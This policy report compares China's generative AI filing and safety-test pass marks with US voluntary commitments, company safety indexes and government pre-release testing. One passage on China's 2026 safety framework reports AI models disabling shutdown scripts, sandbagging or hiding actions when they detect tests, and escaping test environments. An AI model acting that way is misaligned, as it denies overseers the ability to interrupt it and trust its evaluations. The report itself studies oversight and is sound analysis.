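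The second stage takes much more work. The company tests its training data and its model's answers against a national standard, then writes up the results. Under the 2024 version of the standard, the company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did the work itself, the report needed the signatures of its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part of the assessment. A company could report that it did not meet a requirement if it explained why.

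Developers submit the report to the provincial CAC office with the service agreement, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. Sabio also lists a description of the model's architecture, version, training methods and computing resources, and evidence of where the data came from. Each province has its own requirements, and there is no single public national checklist.

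Officials then test the chatbot using accounts the company creates for them. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, which can take several rounds. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, but didn't name those agencies. The interviewees disagreed about whether provincial offices did their own tests or only forwarded the documents to the national CAC, and practice may have differed between provinces.

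Direct testing makes it harder for a developer to mislead the regulator. Sabio reports that applications often stall because the product doesn't match the documents, for example when a safety control described in the assessment is missing from the version officials test. A regulator that received only documents would probably miss such a mismatch.

Once the national CAC accepts the filing, the start-up receives a number that it must display in its product. The provincial office announces the approval, and the national CAC later adds the service to a combined list. The company must then monitor its chatbot, handle complaints and reassess the model after important updates.

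Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang reported, citing lawyers, that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that officials treated registration like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, while Zhang's description better fits the older algorithm filing.

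### What the regulator learns and what the public sees

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) is the earliest close study of the filing system. It compares the first thirty public entries, which the CAC released in August 2022, with the user manual companies followed when filing.

The public entries were usually one page long, with six short answers. Weibo, a social media company, explained that for its "hot search" list it added up a topic's popularity in searches, discussions and reposts, then multiplied the total by an interaction rate. A reader could have guessed most of that without knowing anything about Weibo's algorithm. Sheehan and Du found from screenshots in the manual that the regulator received considerably more, including the list of data sets and the self-assessment. They found no sign that it received the algorithms or their code.

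Sheehan and Du also doubted that the CAC had enough experts to understand the information it received. They cited a report that employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their work to officials at a meeting. But they thought the registry could help officials learn what they didn't know and ask better questions later. That is roughly what happened, since the later procedure for generative AI added direct testing and much more detail about training data.

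The public has gained less information. When Beijing's office approved six more services in October 2026, Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) gave the city's new total, 325, and a telephone number for applicants. Users of a chatbot can find its filing number, intended uses, limitations and a summary of the model behind it, but not the self-assessment, the test scores or any changes officials requested.

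### The 31 risks and the pass marks

TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, set out the technical requirements in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A revised version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), became national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on November 1, 2025.

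Both versions list 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, reputation and privacy.
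- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice and critical infrastructure, where answers must not be badly wrong or useless.

A model can sometimes fail to avoid these risks and still meet the standard. The table converts the standard's percentages into the number of failures allowed in the smallest permitted sample.

| What the developer tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
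|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 answers | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | 15 refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all items | At least 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 |

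The developer must run the 1,000-answer test twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software. It must also reject any source of training data with more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content.

The third test stops developers from passing the second by having a chatbot refuse every question about politics. The questions that the chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so it has to discuss these subjects while staying within the permitted limits.

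The pass mark of 90 percent applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. The developer must have at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. If a collection just meets those minimums, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 questions on terrorism. A model could fail all of them and still pass, because the pass mark allows 100 failures.

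The refusal test has the same weakness. It draws on at least 500 questions, with at least 20 for each of those 17 risks. A sample of 300 would then include about 12 questions on terrorism, and a model that answered all 12 would still be under the limit of 15 answers. Officials might catch such a model when they tested it themselves, but the developer could truthfully report that it had passed.

Developers also write the test questions, which they must update at least once a month. A company could therefore write an easy test, although it has to submit the questions to the regulator. Developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which they update weekly.

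Some of the requirements go beyond content and are useful precautions for any powerful model. Developers must look for backdoors (hidden ways of making a model misbehave), audit their code for security flaws and keep the systems that train a model separate from those that run it.

Neither version requires a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or evade human control. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, and mentioned AI that could deceive people or copy itself, as well as malware and chemical and biological weapons, but the 2025 standard omits that passage. A chatbot that gave instructions for a weapon would presumably fail a question under terrorism or national security. But a developer can pass by training the model to refuse, without measuring what it could do if someone removed that training.

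DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the 2025 standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies brought technical knowledge, but they also had an interest in pass marks they could meet. The American research center CSET, which published the English translation, doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies competed so fiercely and updated their models so quickly.

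The existing procedure could still become more useful against severe dangers. An official who can hold back a chatbot over its answers about separatism could also hold back one that is too good at hacking. Bit Wise pointed out that a licensing system might eventually serve this purpose. The CAC would need different tests and staff who could interpret the results.

### Growth since the ChinaTalk study

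The filing system has grown quickly since Bit Wise's interviews. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20, 2026.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Reported by |
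|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given | Bit Wise |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, from 330 in all of 2025 to 520 in those ten months. These are counts of services and applications, so they don't show how many separate frontier models China has.

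Bit Wise heard in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the thorough review for high-risk models. Local offices have since taken on some of the work by registering hundreds of applications that don't need a full filing. But whether a product needs a full filing depends on whether the company controls or has changed the underlying model, not on how dangerous the product is. For example, a small company that fine-tunes a weak model to write advertisements needs a full filing, while an application that gives new tools to a very capable model that has already been filed may only have to register.

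Filing has also become faster, at least in Beijing. gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported in February that the city did this by giving companies individual guidance. Better guidance could improve applications and save everyone time, but it could also mean that officials now see their job as helping local companies through the process. We can't tell which is happening from the average duration alone.

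The CAC has also extended the system to new kinds of products. The September and October filings included three services that run on phones and one that simulates human interaction. Apple Intelligence was one of the seven phone services announced in July, so a foreign company can complete the process if it adapts its product to Chinese requirements.

### Models that escape the filing

The filing requirement applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Sabio explains that it generally does not cover internal research and development or systems used only by a company's own employees. A Chinese company could therefore train its most capable model, use it for months to write code or design the next model, and never file it.

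This is a serious gap for oversight, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its public launch, or the model could cause damage during the developer's own tests. The filing also comes after training, so it gives officials no chance to stop a training run. They may hear about an internal model from state-backed investors or at meetings with founders, but that depends on the company's willingness to talk.

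It is less clear how the rules apply to products for business customers. Bit Wise found that these products generally faced much lower hurdles than consumer chatbots, although some people in the industry said officials interpreted "public" broadly enough to include certain business products. The study also raised the possibility that companies would launch abroad while waiting for approval at home. Foreign users would then have access to a model before the Chinese regulator had finished testing it.

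### Framework 3.0 and the planned AI law

Chinese experts and officials know about the dangers that the filing tests leave out. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second edition of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The same standards committee, TC260, updates the framework every year, and the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared in September 2026.

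TC260 describes models that have changed or disabled shutdown scripts so they could continue a task. Others have recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models have also exploited flaws in their test environments to break out and enter real computer systems. TC260 warns that such behavior makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

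Both warnings matter for the filing system. A model that can recognize a test might behave well for the CAC's accounts but differently for the public. A model that breaks out of a developer's test environment does so before the developer has to file anything. TC260 also acknowledges that outsiders struggle to check the safety mechanisms of closed models, and that users can remove those of open models.

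The framework covers much of what the filing misses, with guidance for the research and development stage, a scheme for grading risks, and an appendix on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It also calls innovation and development the first priority and favors regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision.

But companies don't have to follow the framework. DataGuidance's *China* described the first edition as general guidance that was neither a law nor a national standard. The same is true of the third edition, whose stated purpose is to build agreement on good practice. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed into new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and has kept its influence by updating the framework each year.

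Guidance can become a national standard quickly, as TC260's February 2024 technical document did in April 2025. The standard dropped the document's warning about deception and weapons, however, so the framework's concerns about loss of control may not reach the filing tests.

A law could also make them binding. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on one, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The agency repeated the promise on November 3 and added that it would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal use, which would close the largest gap in the filing system, but neither announcement created any duties.

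| Document | Legal status | Who has to follow it now |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Providers of public services in mainland China |
| GB 45438-2025, on labeling AI-generated content | Mandatory standard | Providers of generative AI services |
| GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety | Recommended standard | In practice, companies that need the full filing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Nobody |
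| National AI law | Planned | Nobody yet |

*GB/T 45654-2025* is a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates, and most of its sample sizes and pass marks are in an appendix labeled "for reference". Sabio calls it the current technical baseline for the safety assessment, however, so a company that needs CAC approval would be unwise to ignore it. The standard carries weight because officials control whether a product can launch, and they could presumably ask for more than it specifies or accept less.

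The duty to file is backed by stronger enforcement. A company that launches without filing risks a warning, an order to fix the problem, or the removal of its app. Missing filings were also one of the targets of a 2026 CAC campaign, whose first stage dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. That number covers many kinds of violation, so it can't be used to estimate how many companies failed to file.

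### What the filing records cannot show

The CAC publicly lists the services that complete the process but not those that fail. Services rarely fail formally, because a company whose model doesn't satisfy the testers can change it and try again. Some companies may keep trying for a long time, or give up, without appearing in any public record.

In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 percent, or roughly 137, had completed the filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. If none of those 60 had completed it, about 56 percent of the rest had. These figures don't give the pass rate, because nobody outside the government knows how many of the remaining developers had applied.

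The totals also don't show how strict the reviewers are. The public list would look the same whether officials had made all 133 services in the latest batch correct dangerous answers before approving them, asked only for changes to answers about Chinese politics, or approved every service at the first attempt. These are very different cases for a comparison of safety oversight.

Changes after launch are even harder to follow. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, although more than 1,100 services were already on its list. Developers update their chatbots much more often than that. Under the national standard, they should repeat the safety assessment after an important update, but they arrange the assessment themselves and don't have to publish it.

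The CAC could answer many of these questions without revealing trade secrets. For each batch, it could publish how many applicants had to change their models before approval and which of the 31 risks caused the changes.

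## Audits of what companies promise and publish

In July 2023, the same month China issued its binding rules on generative AI, seven American companies made a set of public promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. None of them had to file documents with a regulator or wait for permission to launch. Checking whether the companies kept their promises has to start with what they publish.

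### The eight White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checks the promises of all sixteen companies against the evidence available at the end of 2024. The table describes the eight commitments and gives the companies' average score on each.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
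| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| Information sharing | To exchange information about dangers with governments and other companies | 50% |
| Weight security | To protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders | 17% |
| Outside reports of flaws | To reward people who find weaknesses | 34% |
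| Marking AI content | To develop ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish their models' abilities, limits and safety test results | 64% |
| Research on social risks | To support safety research, privacy, child protection and their own safety teams | 55% |
| Public benefits | To work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to teach people about AI | 35% |

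The companies' commitments to the White House had no legal force, and the White House set up no system for checking them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep or break the other seven without outsiders knowing.

The promises would have been hard to enforce in any case because of their wording. Companies committed to "protecting children", for example, without saying from what or how. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it allowed a company to release a new model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without keeping any of the promises. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signing company's own best.

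The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody revoked the commitments.

### How the audit scored a promise

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published, not leaks or news reports. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores (24%), in large part because the promises were so vague, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

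One indicator measures whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal model weights. Anthropic received the point because its safety policy referred to an insider risk program. The researchers found nothing relevant from Adobe, so it received no point, and neither did the other fourteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

The average company earned 52 percent of the points, or 54 percent according to the abstract of a shortened version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 percent and Microsoft with 73 percent. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged about 39 percent.

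Weight security had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and eleven companies, including Meta, IBM and Nvidia, scored zero on it. Having so little evidence about it is worrying because a developer can't withdraw a stolen model.

Companies also appear to have given regulators little information. They scored an average of 50 percent on information sharing, but each earned one of the four points just for belonging to a government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government. They had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, test their models. Those agreements were voluntary, whereas China requires developers of public chatbots to submit to government review.

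### What published evidence misses

A company with an excellent but secret program against insider threats would score the same as a company with none, so the fifteen zeros don't show that fifteen companies ignored the danger. Companies have good reasons to keep such programs secret, since publishing their methods could help spies avoid detection. Anthropic's point rests on a passage in a policy document, and the researchers didn't inspect the program, so the point doesn't show that the company takes the precautions it describes.

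They also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when the companies' other actions worked against those steps. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

The scoring inconsistently treats promises that don't apply to a company. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it automatically received all four points for marking such content. Without those four indicators, its score would be 77 percent instead of 80. But some signatories that hardly develop models could still score zero for not protecting model weights. The scoring method therefore explains part of the gap between 92 percent on marking content and 17 percent on weight security.

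Later evidence suggests that some of the zeros reflected a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of security. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of thirteen companies described how they protected their model weights. This group of companies only partly overlaps with the earlier one, but Wan and colleagues say that their inquiries prompted some of the new disclosures.

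It is harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with about 43 percent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, a high score may reflect what OpenAI or Google would have done anyway. The researchers recommend precise wording and a public progress report after six months to make future promises easier to check. Anthropic already keeps a web page that shows its promises and the corresponding actions.

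### Two indexes that compare American and Chinese companies

Unlike the White House audit, two regular indexes cover Chinese developers. For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, labor and computing power behind a model, 30 the model and its tests, and 36 its distribution and use. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports. Seven supplied them, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. All thirteen could then challenge their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

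The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, not far above the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Much of the fall may come from harder questions, since only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point by saying that its language model could generate text. The four companies that joined the index in 2025 also lowered the average, because they scored below it.

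Some evidence, however, points to greater secrecy. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses safety more directly and relies more on judgment. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of a safety institute in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its priorities affect what the index measures. One of the index's six subjects is "existential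 safety", which covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity, and no company received more than a D+ for it.

The table compares both indexes for those nine companies and adds the December scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The safety scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

| Company | Country | Weights of main model in 2025 | Transparency, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety, December 2025 | Safety, July 2026 |
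|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed | 46 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | US | Closed | 41 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| OpenAI | US | Closed | 35 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | 32 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Meta | US | Open | 31 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Alibaba | China | Open | 26 | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | France | Closed | 18 | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |
| xAI | US | Closed | 14 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
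| Z.ai | China | Open | Not scored | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |

The three leaders' scores hardly moved between December and July. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on a 0.03-point drop. DeepSeek and xAI each lost about half a point. The institute added two indicators on current harms between the editions, so small changes in score mean little.

Companies became more willing to cooperate with this index, at least for a time. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time that winter.

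### Country, size, openness or customers

American companies averaged 43 on the Transparency Index, and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. But the American group includes IBM (95) and Writer (72), which do not compete with OpenAI or DeepSeek to build the most capable model. The five American companies in the table average 33, and one of them, xAI, scored well below both Chinese developers.

The difference is larger on the Safety Index, where those five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones averaged 0.74. American companies took all the top places. Country predicts rank poorly near the bottom, where xAI scored lower than Alibaba and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral came last.

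Similar totals can also hide very different disclosures. OpenAI scored 35 on the Transparency Index and DeepSeek 32, yet they received different results on 47 of the 100 indicators:

| Subject | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as its design | 0% | 75% |
| Computing power | 0% | 44% |
| Risks and risk tests | 60% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |

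An engineer would learn more from DeepSeek, but someone who wanted to know whether a model was dangerous would learn more from OpenAI.

Some of DeepSeek's zeros may reflect a difference between the two countries' systems. One monitoring indicator gives a point to developers that coordinate evaluations with government bodies. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba received it, although Chinese officials test public chatbots before approving them. The index is based on public documents, so a confidential filing earns no credit, however thorough it is. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators may assume Western arrangements and that Chinese companies may work with their government in other ways.

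Companies that released their models' weights averaged 50 on transparency, compared with 35 for those that didn't. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference, since the other three open developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30. Open weights also let outsiders test a model, a benefit that a score based on documents largely does not measure.

Company size makes almost no difference if xAI is counted as an established technology company, with established companies averaging 41 and start-ups 40. Wan and colleagues classify xAI as established but leave it out of their published average of 46.4 for that group.

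Scores differ most clearly by type of customer. Four developers that sell mainly to businesses average 68, those that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers average about 23. A bank or hospital that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests. This is some evidence that competition can reward openness when buyers know what to ask.

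That incentive seems weaker near the frontier. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, which is little by the standards of leading developers. Wan and colleagues found that the companies thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about it. Only four of the thirteen companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, while twelve published tests of what their models could do. Companies have a commercial reason to publish good capability results, which attract customers, but evidence of risk may expose them to lawsuits.

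### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework explains which severe dangers a company tests for, how much risk it considers unacceptable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

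Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's by early 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there can't explain those frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs later, which is consistent with a public deadline having helped.

Z.ai made less progress. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute reported that the company was still developing a plan for existential risk. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai a D- for its work on a safety framework both then and in July 2026. Alibaba, which had promised nothing in Seoul, rose from an F to a D- over the same period.

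But Mistral did sign, and it received an F for safety frameworks in July, while xAI received a D. The transparency researchers found in 2025 that neither company disclosed what level of risk it would consider unacceptable. So weak follow-through was not limited to China, and one Chinese signatory is too few to judge Chinese companies' promises in general.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

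Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, the company issued a new version without the promise to pause.

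Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available.

The company had also hoped that governments would act as AI became more dangerous, but they had moved slowly. One company might be unable to provide some safeguards for future models alone. For example, the company cited a RAND finding that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

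Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund describe a further problem with the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause.

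The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Part of the dispute is over what Anthropic had promised. The old policy already made the promise conditional, with an escape clause in case competitors were less careful. Williams and Freund note that many people still believed the promise was binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

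Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to support it on balance. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic also left its existing safeguards in place. They still think something real was lost, because the old promise made releasing a dangerous model more embarrassing. A company that stopped work would also have sent governments a much stronger warning than one that published a worrying report and carried on.

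In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if it judges they add significant risk. This could give outsiders information that China's filing system generally doesn't collect. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, decides what to remove from the public version, and requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. The new policy improves public transparency but weakens the company's commitment to stop.

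The promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

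### From promises to law

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they came quickly. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, two years before the European Union's rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect. Had governments waited for a law, the public would have had even less information about safety during those years.

The promises also gave lawmakers something to copy. Anthropic credits frameworks like its own with informing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, and Williams and Freund agree. Similarly, in China, a technical document on generative AI became a national standard about a year later. In both cases, companies and officials could try out rules before making them more formal.

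If oversight relies on promises alone, the least careful companies can do very little. Apple and OpenAI made the same commitments to the White House, but Apple scored 13 percent and OpenAI scored 83 percent. A law can require every large developer to publish a safety framework, but if it lets companies choose their own limits, they can still relax those limits when a competitor gets ahead.

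## Government testing of American models before release

Auditors who work from public documents can score only what companies choose to publish, but a government can ask for more. Since 2023, the US government has done so. It first legally required companies to report, then relied on voluntary agreements instead, and in June 2026 added a classified test of models' hacking ability.

### From a duty to report to voluntary agreements

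President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests. The company didn't need permission to continue, so officials received information but no power to stop the work. Developers know how much computing power they use, so they could easily tell whether they had to report, but computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

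President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 remained in effect. These went further than the duty to report in one respect, because government testers received the models themselves, before and after public release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements left out some frontier developers and had no provision for telling the public about the tests. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, records a joint pre-release test by the institute and its British counterpart.

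The administration turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025 and has since had trouble keeping anyone in charge of it. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that the researcher Collin Burns had led it for only four days that April, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. If they were right, that is a bad sign for the testing agency's independence. Chris Fall, appointed in April, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

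### The June 2026 order, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, mainly addresses hacking. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that AI can now find unknown flaws in software, write the code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help. The third section of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a testing procedure.

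The procedure starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop the benchmark, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

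The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, and developers learn the result only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers can't opt out of the assessment, and quotes the head of a technology think tank, who objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark. But the NSA would normally need a developer's cooperation to test a model that nobody outside the company can use yet.

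A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These might be banks, hospitals or utilities that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The order sets no minimum interval between the release to partners and public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days of government access. The shorter period sets a company back less against its competitors, but gives testers a third as much time to find problems.

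The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The section's last clause rules out using it to create a mandatory license, permit or approval for new models. Officials who find something alarming therefore can't rely on the order to block a release. However, the Commerce Department used export controls ten days later to make Anthropic suspend two models.

In the inspection model described earlier, a voluntary program has a penalty of zero, so a company will take part only if it expects some benefit, such as closer work with the security agencies, or fears what the government could do under other laws. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks.

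The table compares the three American arrangements with China's filing procedure.

| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | What officials can learn | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, above a set amount of computing power | Training activity, protection of weights, red-team results | The reporting rules, but not the reports |
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | No | How the models perform in the government's own tests | Whatever the testers decide to publish |
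| Executive Order 14409 | No, except that developers can't refuse the NSA's assessment | How covered models perform before trusted partners receive them | The order, but not the benchmark or the detailed rules |
| China's generative AI filing | Yes, for public services | Data sources, the developer's test results, the working product | The pass marks and the list of approved services |

Of the four procedures, the Chinese one gives officials the clearest power over a launch, but it lacks a test of hacking ability like the NSA's.

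### The framework of August 2026

The order left most of the practical rules to a "voluntary framework", which the administration finished around August 1. White House staff presented it to companies on August 4. Officials haven't published it, so descriptions of its contents come from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

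Restricting access during the review could improve safety, because a developer's own staff might otherwise use a dangerous model for weeks while officials were still testing it. China's filing system leaves this gap open. The precautions also matter because government access creates its own risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

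White House staff reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were almost ready for release. Testers then examine something close to the product customers will use, so their findings are less likely to be out of date at launch. But as with China's filing, a warning at that stage comes too late to prevent a risky training run.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones. Officials apparently saw the problem, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending testing to open-weight models.

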